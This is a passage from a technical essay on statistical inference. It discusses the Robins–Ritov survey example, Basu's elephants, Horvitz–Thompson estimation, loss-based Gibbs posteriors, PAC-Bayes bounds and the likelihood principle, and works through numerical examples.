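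In the debate that followed, Sims replied that independence is a poor way to express ignorance. If β and g were unrelated, one could drop the untested people and treat the rest as a random sample. The main danger is that β and g are correlated, and a prior that makes β and g independent comes close to assuming they are not. This objection seems right for priors under which the strata are also independent of one another, because with a million independent strata, any correlation between β and g would almost certainly be tiny.

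Ritov and colleagues show that matching Horvitz–Thompson is not enough to make a prior reasonable. They construct one in which the expected infection rate p in a stratum satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = τ/g,

where τ is a single unknown number. The resulting estimate of μ agrees closely with Horvitz–Thompson. But in the first population, an average of 0.5 requires τ = 0, which puts the expected rate at 0.5 in every stratum. The posterior is then right about the whole population but badly wrong about the people who were easy to test. It puts their infection rate near 0.5, although only 900 of 4,500 tested positive. Ritov and colleagues give this kind of failure as a general warning. A prior designed for one target can be inconsistent for another, and a Bayesian is supposed to use the same posterior for both.

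Robins and Wasserman call the deliberate search for such priors "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would bother when the frequentist estimator is available. Dan Simpson rejects the charge in *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022). He starts with independent priors for the strata, computes the posterior without using g, and then uses the known sampling probabilities to estimate the population average from it. The result is close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Simpson regards this as taking the posterior seriously and adding information about how the sample relates to the population.

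The procedure is sensible, but its last step is not Bayesian updating. A tested person with g = 0.1 receives a weight of 10, so she represents herself and nine untested people, mostly in other strata. Under Simpson's prior, her result carries no information about those people. The weight is justified on frequentist grounds, because it gives the right average over repeated sampling.

### Whether the prior can express a belief

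Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, returns to the problem as one of seven examples against subjective Bayesianism, the view that a prior should state what the analyst believes. He supposes that somebody who knew nothing about the outcomes set the sampling probabilities to save money on a different survey. An analyst would then honestly believe that the probabilities and the outcomes are unrelated, and one who acts on this belief will report roughly the average of the observed outcomes. As the sample grows, this approaches the g-weighted average of β, which is 0.26 in the first population.

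Ritov accepts that a Bayesian can divide the population by the value of g, give each group its own unknown average, and so reproduce Horvitz–Thompson. He denies that this expresses a belief. In his view, someone who thinks g and β are unrelated, or at most weakly related in some unknown way, cannot sincerely adopt a prior that lets the outcome rate vary freely with g.

That depends on how many values g takes. If it takes two, a prior that allows two different infection rates is ordinary. An analyst can doubt that the rates differ much and still use a prior weak enough for 5,000 tests to settle the question. If g takes a different value for almost everyone, she has to specify how smoothly the infection rate changes with g, and Ritov's objection becomes much stronger. Horvitz–Thompson requires no such assumption.

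A belief that g and β are almost unrelated is enough to justify using the plain average in a small survey but not in a very large one. Suppose the infection rates in the two halves are 0.49 and 0.51. The average of tested people then approaches 0.492 instead of the true 0.5. With a sample of 10,000, this bias of 0.008 is about as large as the standard error, and the plain average is slightly more accurate overall than Hájek's weighted one. With a million people and correspondingly more strata, the bias is 11 times the standard error, and the weighted average is nearly seven times as accurate.

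### Correlation by chance

A Bayesian might still say that the bad cases are too improbable to worry about. If separate processes determine infection and testing costs, it would be a strange coincidence for β to be high exactly where g is low. Ritov and colleagues reply that such coincidences are common when neighbouring values resemble each other. Two independent random walks will often show a large positive or negative correlation, because each tends to drift in one direction for a long time. Infection rates and testing costs may both vary gradually from one region to the next, so they could be strongly correlated by chance in the same way.

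They illustrate this with stopping rules and two unrelated pictures. The unknowns were the pixel brightnesses in an image of a simulated gas jet. The number of noisy measurements of each pixel was proportional to the brightness of the corresponding pixel in a medical image of a spine. A Bayesian with independent normal priors estimated the total brightness with a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.009 for maximum likelihood. When every pixel had a fixed number of measurements, the errors were almost identical (0.0071 and 0.0072). The Bayesian estimate pulls a pixel towards the overall average more strongly when it has fewer measurements, and because the two pictures happened to be correlated, the adjustments did not cancel.

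This example counts against the prior, not the likelihood principle, because the maximum likelihood estimate also ignores the stopping rule and it did well. Ritov and colleagues, however, present the example as a problem for the principle that stopping rules are irrelevant. The infection survey is a stronger objection to the likelihood principle because its likelihood has no useful peak for μ.

They also prove a result in the Bayesian's favour. If a uniformly accurate estimator exists, then any prior leads to a posterior that is accurate for a set of parameter values to which that prior gives probability one. But in high dimensions, the values outside that set can include quite ordinary ones. The independent uniform priors for a million strata, for example, gave practically no probability to an overall infection rate of 0.3.

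### Flat likelihoods in survey sampling

Survey statisticians had faced a starker version of the problem decades earlier. V. P. Godambe and Debabrata Basu considered a finite population in which each unit has its own fixed value, such as a household's income. The parameter is the complete list of values. A known design selects a set s of units with probability p(s), and the statistician records the selected units and their values. The probability of the record is p(s) for every list that agrees with it and zero for every other list.

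The likelihood is thus flat over all populations that fit the sample. In a town of five households, say a random draw picks the second and the fourth, with incomes of £20,000 and £40,000. Each pair of households had probability 1/10, so every list of five incomes with £20,000 second and £40,000 fourth has likelihood 1/10. The mean income is £12,000 if the other three households earn nothing and £612,000 if they earn £1 million each. Both populations have the same likelihood, and p(s) cancels from every such comparison.

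The likelihood becomes informative if the statistician discards the labels showing which households she visited, just as discarding data gave a more useful likelihood function with Sims's Z. The probability of drawing one income of £20,000 and one of £40,000 is then 6/10 if two households in the town earn £20,000 and three earn £40,000. It is only 1/10 if the other three households have quite different incomes. Keeping the labels mainly removes the assumption that households are interchangeable, rather than adding evidence against the unequal town.

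To say anything about the unvisited households, a Bayesian has to assume some connection between them and the visited ones, for instance that all five are exchangeable. A design-based statistician assumes nothing about incomes. She relies on the random selection and justifies her estimate by its average over samples she did not draw. Basu accepted the likelihood principle and concluded that the design should play no part in the analysis once the data have been collected.

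### Basu's elephants

Basu made his case in 1971 with a story about a circus owner who wants the total weight of his 50 elephants but has time to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that Sambo, a middle-sized elephant, was about average in weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample, and they compromise on a design that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

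The draw selects Sambo, who weighs, say, 4 tonnes. The owner is ready to report 200 tonnes, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 4 × 100/99, or about 4.04 tonnes. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant, and if he weighed 6 tonnes, the estimate would have been 6 × 4,900 = 29,400 tonnes.

The estimator is still unbiased, because its average over the 50 possible draws equals the true total. But if every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, its standard deviation is about 1,950 tonnes for a true total of 200, and no draw gives an estimate near the truth. The selection probabilities are unrelated to the elephants' weights, and the estimator uses neither the old records nor the fact that 50 elephants weigh more than one.

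This is a decisive objection to weighting without thought, but it does not refute Robins and Ritov's result. Their guarantee requires a large sample and selection probabilities that stay above some fixed δ. The infection survey has sampling weights of at most 10 and a sample of 10,000 people, whereas the circus has sampling weights of up to 4,900 and a sample of one. Hájek's modification also fixes the circus statistician's estimate. Multiplied by 50 to estimate the total, it gives 50 times the selected elephant's weight, which is 200 tonnes for Sambo and 300 for Jumbo.

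Better estimators predict everyone's outcome from the covariates and use weights based on the known probabilities only to correct the prediction errors. Aronow and colleagues show that, in a randomised trial, a version that fits the prediction on one half of the data and applies it to the other half remains unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong. In the circus example, the predictions are the elephants' recorded weights. If Sambo weighs exactly what his record says, the correction is zero and the estimate is the total of the recorded weights. But if the draw had selected Jumbo, a gain of 0.1 tonnes since the last weighing would have added 490 tonnes to the estimate.

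## Updating beliefs with a loss function instead of a likelihood

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator estimates the infection rate without a model of how infection varies, but it does not give a probability distribution for that rate. A Bayesian who wanted one had to choose a prior for a million strata. Loss-based updating is meant to avoid this by replacing the likelihood with a loss function, so that the statistician needs a prior only for the quantity she cares about.

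### Quantities that a loss defines

For a true distribution P, a loss function l(θ, x) defines the quantity

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ l(θ, x) dP(x).

The absolute error |θ − x| gives the median whatever the shape of P, because raising θ by £1 increases the error by £1 for every household that earns less than θ and reduces it by £1 for every household that earns more.

A less familiar example comes from Wang and Martin (2019), in *Model-free posterior inference on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. Suppose a medical test gives each person a score, and a doctor treats everyone above some threshold as ill. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ill people above the threshold against the share of healthy people above it, as the threshold varies. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher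 score, U, than a randomly chosen healthy person, V:

θ* = P(U > V).

Different distributions of scores can have the same area. If healthy people's scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the area is 0.80 when ill people's scores are normal with mean 1.19 and standard deviation 1, and also when they are normal with mean 1.88 and standard deviation 2. We therefore cannot calculate the probability of a set of scores from the area alone, so θ has no likelihood function.

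The usual model assumes that some increasing transformation makes both groups' scores normal. That transformation is unknown and nobody wants to estimate it, and the assumption can be wrong. Wang and Martin simulated 10,000 cases in each of two groups and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to tell them apart. Both measurements the classifier used were normal within each group, but no increasing transformation made its scores normal in both groups.

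A loss function avoids the model. Let I be 1 if U > V and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be (θ − I)². Its average is

θ² − 2θθ* + θ* = (θ − θ*)² + θ*(1 − θ*),

which is smallest at θ = θ*. In a sample, the best θ is the share of ill–healthy pairs in which the ill person scores higher, the familiar Mann–Whitney statistic.

### A posterior for the median

The loss-based posterior multiplies the prior by the exponential of minus the scaled total loss:

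π(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) exp(−η Σ l(θ, xᵢ)).

Suppose a statistician samples five households from a large town and records incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £1,000,000. She considers three possible medians and, before seeing the data, thinks the highest is twice as probable as each of the others. She measures absolute error in units of £10,000 and sets η = 1. For a median of £20,000, the total loss is 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 98 = 102.

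| Candidate median | Prior | Total loss | exp(101 − loss) | Prior × exponential | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.25 | 102 | 0.368 | 0.092 | 0.262 |
| £30,000 | 0.25 | 101 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.712 |
| £50,000 | 0.50 | 105 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.026 |

Subtracting 101 from every loss only makes the numbers easier to read, since the common factor this introduces cancels when the posterior is normalised. The millionaire household has no more influence than any other household above £50,000. If it had earned £60,000, all three losses would have fallen by 94 and the posterior would be the same. The posterior is only about the median, so unlike a full model, it does not let the statistician predict a sixth household's income.

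### Minimising loss plus divergence

Bissiri and colleagues give two arguments for this formula. One treats the choice of a belief distribution ν as a decision with two costs: the loss on the data, averaged over ν, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ν from the prior. Writing l(θ) for the total loss with η included, the statistician minimises

∫ l(θ) ν(θ) dθ + ∫ ν(θ) log[ν(θ)/π(θ)] dθ.

Since l = −log exp(−l), the two integrals combine into

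∫ ν(θ) log[ν(θ) / (π(θ) exp(−l(θ)))] dθ.

Let Z be the integral of π(θ) exp(−l(θ)), which has to be finite, and let q(θ) = π(θ) exp(−l(θ))/Z. The cost is then

∫ ν(θ) log[ν(θ)/q(θ)] dθ − log Z.

The last term does not depend on ν. The integral is the divergence of ν from q. Because log t ≤ t − 1, this divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when ν = q. The best choice is therefore q, the loss-based posterior.

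For the five households, with 101 again subtracted from each loss, the expected loss plus the divergence from the prior is 2.25 if the prior is kept. Putting all the probability on £30,000 gives a total of log 4, or 1.39, all of it divergence. The posterior in the table gives 1.05, the lowest total for any distribution over the three candidates.

This argument depends on how one measures distance from the prior. An earlier paper, *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (Bissiri and Walker, 2012), considered a broad family of divergences and required that updating in batches give the same result as updating all at once. Of these, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, up to a constant multiple, meets this requirement for every loss function.

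The chi-squared divergence shows what goes wrong with the others. It leads to the rule

posterior/prior = 1 + ½(average loss under the prior − loss).

Suppose the candidates are £20,000 and £30,000, with equal prior probabilities, and the incomes are £30,000 and £40,000. For each income, the loss is one unit greater for £20,000 than for £30,000. Updating on one income at a time raises the probability of £30,000 from 0.5 to 0.625 and then to 0.742, whereas updating on both together gives 0.75. The exponential rule gives 0.881 either way.

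Minimising the other term, the averaged loss, by itself would put all the probability on £30,000, however few households she had sampled. The spread of the posterior comes entirely from the divergence, so it depends on how heavily the divergence is weighted relative to the loss.

### Five assumptions about updating

The other argument has no costs to minimise. Bissiri and colleagues suppose that some rule turns a prior and a loss function into a posterior, and they make five assumptions about it:

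- Updating on one batch of data and then another gives the same posterior as updating once on the sum of their losses.
- Ruling out some values of θ before the update gives the same posterior as ruling them out afterwards.
- If the loss goes up for some values of θ and stays the same for the rest, the values with the higher loss receive less posterior probability.
- A loss that is the same for every θ leaves the prior unchanged.
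- Adding a constant to the loss of every θ makes no difference.

The proof is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Let φ(d, t) be the updated odds of candidate A against candidate B, where t is the prior odds and d is how much more loss A has than B. Only the difference d matters, because adding a constant to both losses changes nothing. Now add a candidate C with the same loss as B. Since one may rule out any candidate before updating, each pair's odds change as if the remaining candidate did not exist. The odds of B against C, say s, stay the same. The odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times s, both before and after the update, so

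φ(d, ts) = φ(d, t) s.

Setting t = 1 shows that updating multiplies the prior odds s by a factor, φ(d, 1), that depends only on the difference in loss. Batch coherence, the first assumption, then requires

φ(d + e, 1) = φ(d, 1) φ(e, 1).

The factor must also decrease as d increases. The only decreasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so the factor is exp(−ηd) for some positive η.

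The theorem applies to a parameter with three possible values. Bissiri and colleagues considered it straightforward to extend the theorem to a countably infinite set of values, and Bissiri and Walker (2019) extended it to subsets of the real line in *On general Bayesian inference using loss functions*.

This works only with three or more values. With two, a different rule also satisfies all five assumptions. It converts A's probability to a normal z-score (0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1), subtracts d, and converts back. This rule gives the same result whether the data are processed in batches or all at once, because subtracting d and then e is the same as subtracting d + e. With three values, the assumption about ruling out values excludes this rule, so the result depends on that assumption as much as on batch coherence.

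### What a sceptic could refuse

The assumptions about constant losses are hard to object to, and so is the assumption that a higher loss should lower the probability. The assumption about ruling out values is ordinary conditional probability, and someone who wants beliefs to be probabilities should accept it. But the theorem does not show that beliefs have to be probabilities. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) represents uncertainty by possibility functions, whose largest value is 1 and whose values need not sum to a fixed total. The paper starts from similar assumptions and derives the same product of prior and exponentiated loss, divided by its maximum instead of its total.

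Batch coherence is more open to question, because it assumes that losses add up across batches. The loss for the area under the ROC curve doesn't add up this way, because it compares each ill person with each healthy person. Suppose one ill person with a score of 4 and one healthy person with a score of 5 arrive first, followed by two ill people with scores of 7 and 9 and a healthy person with a score of 3. The ill person scores higher in two of the three pairs within batches, but in five of the six pairs overall. Updating batch by batch leaves out the three pairs whose members arrived in different batches.

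One can fix this by letting the second batch's loss include comparisons with people in the first. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) extends the theory to losses of this kind, in which the contribution of later data depends on earlier data. It applies the theory to models in which the analyst limits how much a doubtful component can influence the others.

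The premise most open to objection, which is not among the five, is that the data affect the posterior only through the loss function. Under squared error, the two sets of counts from the Poisson example, 1, 2, 3, 10, 14 and 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, both have a total loss of 5(θ − 6)² plus a constant. With the same prior and the same η, the posteriors for the mean are therefore identical, although the first set is far more scattered. The statistician can choose a smaller η for the scattered counts, but the theorem does not cover that use of the data.

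The quantity of interest also does not determine the loss, because the same quantity can minimise several different losses. The median minimises the average of |log θ − log x| as well as the average of |θ − x|. With the logarithmic loss and η = 1, the posterior probabilities of £20,000, £30,000 and £50,000 in the example are 0.27, 0.41 and 0.32. No choice of η makes the two losses give the same posterior for these data, because they differ in shape as well as scale.

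Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, advocate loss-based posteriors but do not find coherence alone a compelling reason to use them. They judge a posterior by how reliable its conclusions would be in repeated samples. This seems the safer justification, since the coherence theorem applies equally to posteriors with good and bad values of η.

### Bayes' theorem and the scale of the loss

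If the statistician believes a model with density f(x | θ), the natural loss is −log f(x | θ). With η = 1,

π(θ) exp(Σ log f(xᵢ | θ)) = π(θ) ∏ f(xᵢ | θ),

and normalising this gives Bayes' theorem. Bissiri and Walker justify the logarithm by noting that it is the only smooth loss that is both proper and local. Proper means that the true density has the lowest expected loss, and local means that the loss depends only on the density at the outcome that occurred.

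The scale of any other loss is arbitrary, because doubling the loss doesn't change θ*. For the median, even the choice of currency unit therefore affects the posterior. The posteriors below use the same five incomes, the same prior and η = 1.

| Unit of loss | £20,000 | £30,000 | £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 0.279 | 0.308 | 0.413 |
| £10,000 | 0.262 | 0.712 | 0.026 |
| £1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | practically 0 |

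A change of unit cancels in an ordinary Bayesian analysis, but in a loss-based update it multiplies the exponent by a constant. Batch coherence doesn't determine the scale η, since η(l₁ + l₂) = ηl₁ + ηl₂ for every η. The proof from the five assumptions also leaves η free, and the 2012 theorem about divergences leaves an equivalent constant free.

The statistician also cannot simply estimate η along with θ. Absolute errors are never negative, so exp(−η Σ|θ − xᵢ|) is largest at η = 0, which means ignoring the data. A full model would prevent this. The Laplace density, (η/2) exp(−η|x − θ|), contains the same exponential, but its factor of η/2 penalises small η. That factor is needed to make the probabilities of all possible incomes add up to one, which a loss does not have to do. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif find the same problem with possibility functions and conclude that "one cannot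 learn how well one knows something".

Updating with a loss function is useful when there is no probability model for the information or data. Bissiri and colleagues represent an expert's remark that "θ is close to 0" as a loss proportional to θ², without specifying how probable the remark was. They also put a posterior on ways of grouping 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. The natural loss for a grouping is the squared differences between each vote share and its group's average, whereas a grouping alone does not assign probabilities to the votes. The analysis favoured three groups of states and three periods, with considerable uncertainty about whether Virginia and North Carolina belong together.

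Bissiri and colleagues calibrated η for that analysis by comparing the loss with that of random groupings. Two versions of the calibration gave 0.0012 and 0.0036, which they describe as quite stable. But if two groupings are equally plausible beforehand and differ in loss by 8,000, the smaller value gives odds of 15,000 to one in favor of the grouping with the lower loss, and the larger value gives about three trillion to one. A difference of 8,000 is roughly the gap between typical groupings with two and three sets of states over three periods.

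### Gibbs posteriors and PAC-Bayes bounds

The formula is older than these two derivations, and Tong Zhang studied it in 2006 as information risk minimisation. Others call the result a Gibbs posterior, after the Gibbs distribution in statistical physics, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Here the loss corresponds to the energy and η to the inverse temperature.

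Machine learning researchers reached it through PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). These limit how much worse a method will do on new data than on the data used to fit it. David McAllester proved an early one in 1999, for independent observations and losses between 0 and 1. Let R(θ) be the true average loss and Rₙ(θ) the average over n observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution ν satisfies

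average of R under ν ≤ average of Rₙ under ν + √[(KL(ν, π) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8)/(2n − 1)].

For 10,000 observations, a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.044. If classifiers drawn from ν have an average error rate of 10% on the data, their average error rate on new cases would be at most 14.4%. With five observations, the square root is above 1, so the bound is useless.

Later bounds take the divergence out of the square root and add it to the average loss with a fixed weight. Minimising such a bound means minimising loss plus divergence, so the solution is again the loss-based posterior. The justification is quite different, though, because the bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, whether or not anyone believes it. Bissiri and colleagues point out that minimising an upper bound on the loss does not make the solution an update of anyone's beliefs. They are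 right, but the bound guarantees something about performance on new data, which the axioms do not.

### How fast the posterior concentrates

A posterior concentrates if nearly all its probability ends up close to θ* as the sample grows. Syring and Martin (2022), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, prove that this happens when the prior puts enough probability near θ* and the data reliably favor θ* over values farther away. The second condition requires the average of exp(−ηD) to be below 1 by a margin that grows with the distance between θ and θ*, where D = l(θ, x) − l(θ*, x) is the excess loss.

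This limits η. If D is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(−ηD) is exp(−ηm + η²v/2), which is below 1 only if η < 2m/v. A larger η gives too much weight to chance fluctuations that favour a wrong value. When the condition holds in a smooth problem with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior concentrates at the usual rate of 1/√n.

The median can violate this condition. If θ exceeds the true median by a, every household that earns more than θ has D = −a and contributes exp(ηa) to the average. In a town where top incomes follow a power law, the share of such households shrinks more slowly than exp(ηa) grows as a increases, so the average exceeds 1 for large enough a. Syring and Martin therefore extend their results to losses that satisfy the condition only near θ*.

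The newest result applies to finite samples. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, assume a bounded set of parameter values and an excess loss whose fluctuations are small when its average is small, with a constant L relating the two. For small enough η, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior average of the excess loss is at most

[2/((1 − ηL/2)ηn)] × [λ log n + log(2/δ) + C],

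where C does not depend on n. The number λ measures the effective complexity of the problem and is never more than half the number of parameters.

λ can be much less than half the number of parameters. Suppose we estimate a table of 1,000 viewers' ratings of 20 films as the product of two smaller matrices, with five hidden traits for each viewer and film, although one trait would be enough. Half the number of parameters is 2,550 (there are 5,100), but λ is only 547.5. Many different parameter values produce the same table, and the bound includes no penalty for choosing among them.

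The guarantee is loose in simple cases. For 10,000 yes-or-no observations, squared-error loss, a uniform prior on the probability of "yes" and η = 1/33, a sharper form of the bound puts the posterior average of the squared error below about 0.08 with 95% probability. The actual average is about 0.0017. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error shrinks with n than for predicting its size.

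Concentration also doesn't guarantee that the posterior has the right width. Wang and Martin prove that their posterior for the area under the ROC curve concentrates on the true value. With a flat prior, its standard deviation is about 1/√(2ηmn) for m ill and n healthy people, which is about 0.007 when there are 100 of each and η = 1. If the area is 0.80 and the scores are normal with equal variances, the estimate's standard error is about 0.031. Like a pairwise likelihood, the posterior counts the same measurements many times, since the 10,000 pairs come from only 200 people. Wang and Martin therefore tune η until the posterior intervals have the right coverage, which here requires η to be about 0.05.

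## Whether loss-based updating obeys the likelihood principle

Wang and Martin's choice of η for the area under the ROC curve depends on how often their intervals would contain the truth in repeated samples, and the likelihood principle excludes that kind of information. Whether this violates the principle depends on what a loss-based posterior represents and what the statistician assumes about the source of her data.

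### Beliefs and decision rules

Bissiri and colleagues call the loss-based posterior a "valid coherent representation of subjective uncertainty" about the quantity that minimises the average loss. They deny that it approximates some other, more genuine posterior. Part of their argument is that the statistician has a well-defined unknown, a prior for it and new information about it, so there must be a right way to update the prior with that information.

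McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) accept the formula but dispute this reading. They distinguish belief posteriors from decision posteriors. A belief posterior is a conditional probability, so it needs a joint probability model for θ and the data, and it is based on axioms of rational choice such as Savage's. A decision posterior is a rule for choosing θ at random, based on the statistician's preferences among such rules. In the example with five incomes and three candidate medians, £30,000 had a posterior weight of 0.71. That weight is a 71% probability that the median is £30,000 if the posterior is a belief, but an instruction to announce £30,000 on 71% of occasions if it is a decision rule.

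Their main theorem describes when the first reading is available. The loss-based posterior agrees with an ordinary Bayesian posterior for all data exactly when

l(θ, x) = −(1/η) log p(x | θ) + c(x)

for some statistical model p and some term c(x) that does not involve θ. The proof is short. If the two posteriors agree at x, then exp(−ηl(θ, x)) and p(x | θ) must be proportional as functions of θ, and taking logarithms gives the equation. In the other direction, c(x) contributes a constant factor, which cancels when the posterior is normalised.

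For every other loss, McAlinn and Takanashi offer only the decision reading, but someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise. The three candidate medians had total losses of 102, 101 and 105, so she should announce £30,000. A spread-out posterior makes sense as a decision rule only if she also dislikes moving away from some default rule. The Kullback–Leibler penalty in the derivation of the update represents that dislike, and the "prior" is then the default rule, not an opinion about the town.

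Bissiri and colleagues defend the belief reading by arguing that it would be incoherent to prefer, as a statement of belief, a distribution whose average loss under the true distribution of the data is higher than another's. But this ranks distributions by how well they would perform as decisions. The highest-ranked distribution puts all its probability on the true minimiser, so a statistician who does not know where the minimiser is cannot use the ranking to decide how much doubt to express.

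The claim that an update must exist is more persuasive, but the update need not be the exponential one. A Bayesian who assumes only that the households are independent draws from an unknown distribution P can put a prior on P, apply Bayes' theorem, and derive the posterior for the median. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, use a limiting case of this approach, the Bayesian bootstrap. The bootstrap gives the observed values random weights that sum to one, finds the θ with the smallest weighted loss, and repeats this many times with new weights.

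For incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £1,000,000, the Bayesian bootstrap gives the five values probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16 of being the median. A loss-based posterior using absolute loss and a flat prior on the same five values cannot match these probabilities for any η. The lowest and highest incomes have total losses of 105 and 390, in units of £10,000, so any positive η makes the lowest more probable, whereas the Bayesian bootstrap gives them equal probability. The Bayesian bootstrap is crude because it treats unobserved incomes as impossible, but its probabilities are still beliefs about the median under a stated assumption about the data.

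### Losses that are likelihoods in disguise

Some common losses pass McAlinn and Takanashi's test. With squared loss, exp(−η(x − θ)²) is proportional to a normal density with mean θ and variance 1/(2η). With absolute loss, exp(−η|x − θ|) is proportional to a Laplace density. A statistician who uses either loss for a "model-free" analysis gets the same posterior as a Bayesian who assumes the corresponding model with a known scale.

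McAlinn and Takanashi also give a corollary that is easier to check. It says that the update is Bayesian if and only if the total of exp(−ηl(θ, x)) over all possible data is the same for every θ. The "if" half is right, because dividing by a constant total turns the exponentiated loss into a probability distribution for each θ. The "only if" half is wrong as it stands. Take the loss −log p(x | θ) + x, with η = 1, for an exponential waiting time x with mean θ. The extra x does not involve θ, so the posterior is the ordinary Bayesian one. But the total is

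∫ e⁻ˣ (1/θ) e^(−x/θ) dx = 1/(1 + θ),

which is 1/2 when θ = 1 and 1/4 when θ = 3. The theorem allows for a term c(x), and the corollary has to allow for it too. The correct condition is that some positive weight a(x), free of θ, makes the weighted total constant.

| Loss, with η = 1 | Total of exp(−loss) over possible data | Likelihood for some model? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, (x − θ)² | 1.77 for every θ | Yes, normal |
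| Absolute, \|x − θ\| | 2 for every θ | Yes, Laplace |
| −log p(x \| θ) + x, exponential p | 1/(1 + θ) | Yes, after weighting by eˣ |
| Scale, y²/(2σ²) | 2.51σ | No |
| Hinge | 0.74 at score 0, 1.14 at score 1 | No |

Two of these losses fail even with the corrected condition. The scale loss y²/(2σ²), for data y and unknown σ, is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution without its log σ term. At every nonzero y, exp(−y²/(2σ²)) increases with σ, so every weighted total does too. Omitting the log σ term also distorts estimation, because the loss is then lowest at an infinite σ whatever the data.

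The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is a loss for which exp(−loss) is not proportional to a likelihood. The classifier gives a case a score s, the true label y is 1 or −1, and the loss is max(0, 1 − ys), which is zero only if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. If exp(−loss) were proportional to a likelihood, we could give each label a fixed weight so that the weighted sum of exp(−loss) over the two labels was the same for every s. The weights would have to be equal for the sums at s = 1 and s = −1 to match. But with equal weights, the sum at s = 1 is about one and a half times the sum at s = 0, so no such weights exist.

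The theorem requires only that some model exists, not that anyone believes it. Absolute loss in units of £10,000 with η = 1 corresponds to a Laplace model in which an income at least £970,000 above the median has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴³. One of the five households had such an income. The update therefore agrees with Bayes' theorem, but under a model that a statistician who has seen the data could hardly accept.

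Martin and Syring give a medical example for which they find no plausible model. Doctors want to know the smallest improvement in, say, blood pressure that patients can feel. This is defined as the cutoff θ that best predicts whether a patient reports a benefit, so the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. For each patient, exp(−loss) adds up to 1 + e⁻¹ over the two possible reports, whatever θ is. Dividing by that sum gives a model in which every patient above the cutoff reports a benefit with probability 0.73 and every patient below it with probability 0.27, however far their improvement is from the cutoff. Martin and Syring are right that this is implausible. In their simulations with 50, 100 and 200 patients, the η that gave 95% intervals the right coverage fell as the number of patients grew. Changing η changes the model's probabilities, and someone who believed the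 model would not change them because the study had recruited more people.

### The loss principle

McAlinn and Takanashi describe the likelihood principle as "not generally applicable" to decision posteriors and replace it with a "loss principle". An exact version, modelled on Birnbaum's condition, fixes the prior, the loss function and η. Let L(θ, x) be the total loss for data x. If

L(θ, x) = L(θ, y) + c for every θ,

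where c does not depend on θ, then x and y must lead to the same posterior. The formula guarantees this, since exp(−ηc) is a constant factor and cancels.

When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and η = 1, two losses differ by a constant exactly when the corresponding likelihoods differ by a constant factor. The loss principle is then equivalent to the likelihood principle for a Bayesian with a fixed prior. For any other loss, which data sets count as equivalent depends on the loss the statistician chooses. For example, the counts 1, 2, 3, 10, 14 and the counts 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 are equivalent under squared loss but not under absolute loss, which is lowest at 3 for the first set and at 6 for the second.

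This example also shows how a loss-based update can violate the likelihood principle. The two sets have proportional Poisson likelihoods, so anyone who accepts the Poisson model but updates with absolute loss violates even the weak likelihood principle, though she would have little reason to use that loss.

If a statistician instead assumes only independent draws from an unknown P, her likelihood is the product of P(xᵢ), and the parameter is P itself. Two samples have likelihoods that are proportional as functions of P only if they contain the same values equally often. Any loss that is summed over observations then has the same total for both samples, so her loss-based update obeys the likelihood principle if the loss, η and prior are fixed in advance. Like the likelihood for P, the update does not depend on the stopping rule.

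So "not generally applicable" is too broad. It is true when the information is an expert's remark or a grouping of states, to which nobody has assigned probabilities. But most theory about loss-based posteriors assumes independent draws from P, and that assumption is enough for the likelihood principle to apply.

Some losses violate the principle even when nobody adjusts η. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) recommends losses that are less sensitive than the log-likelihood to a few outlying observations. One of them comes from the density power divergence, and in its simplest form the loss for a discrete outcome x is

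½ Σ f(y | θ)² − f(x | θ), with the sum over all possible outcomes y.

The sum in this loss includes outcomes that did not occur. Suppose a statistician treats nine heads and three tails as a single outcome and sets η = 1. Updating with this loss multiplies the odds of θ = 0.75 against θ = 0.5 by 1.21 if she planned twelve tosses, and by 1.10 if she planned to toss until the third tail. The likelihood ratio is 4.8 under both plans. If she enters the tosses one at a time instead, the loss reduces to squared error minus a constant, and the update is the same under both plans.

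*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* defends such losses by arguing that the likelihood principle is no longer a reasonable requirement when the model is wrong. The data may contain information that the likelihood of an incorrect model leaves out, as the two sets of Poisson counts do. But as in that case, someone who stops believing the model can still apply the principle to a larger one.

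### Ten heights from ten people or from five

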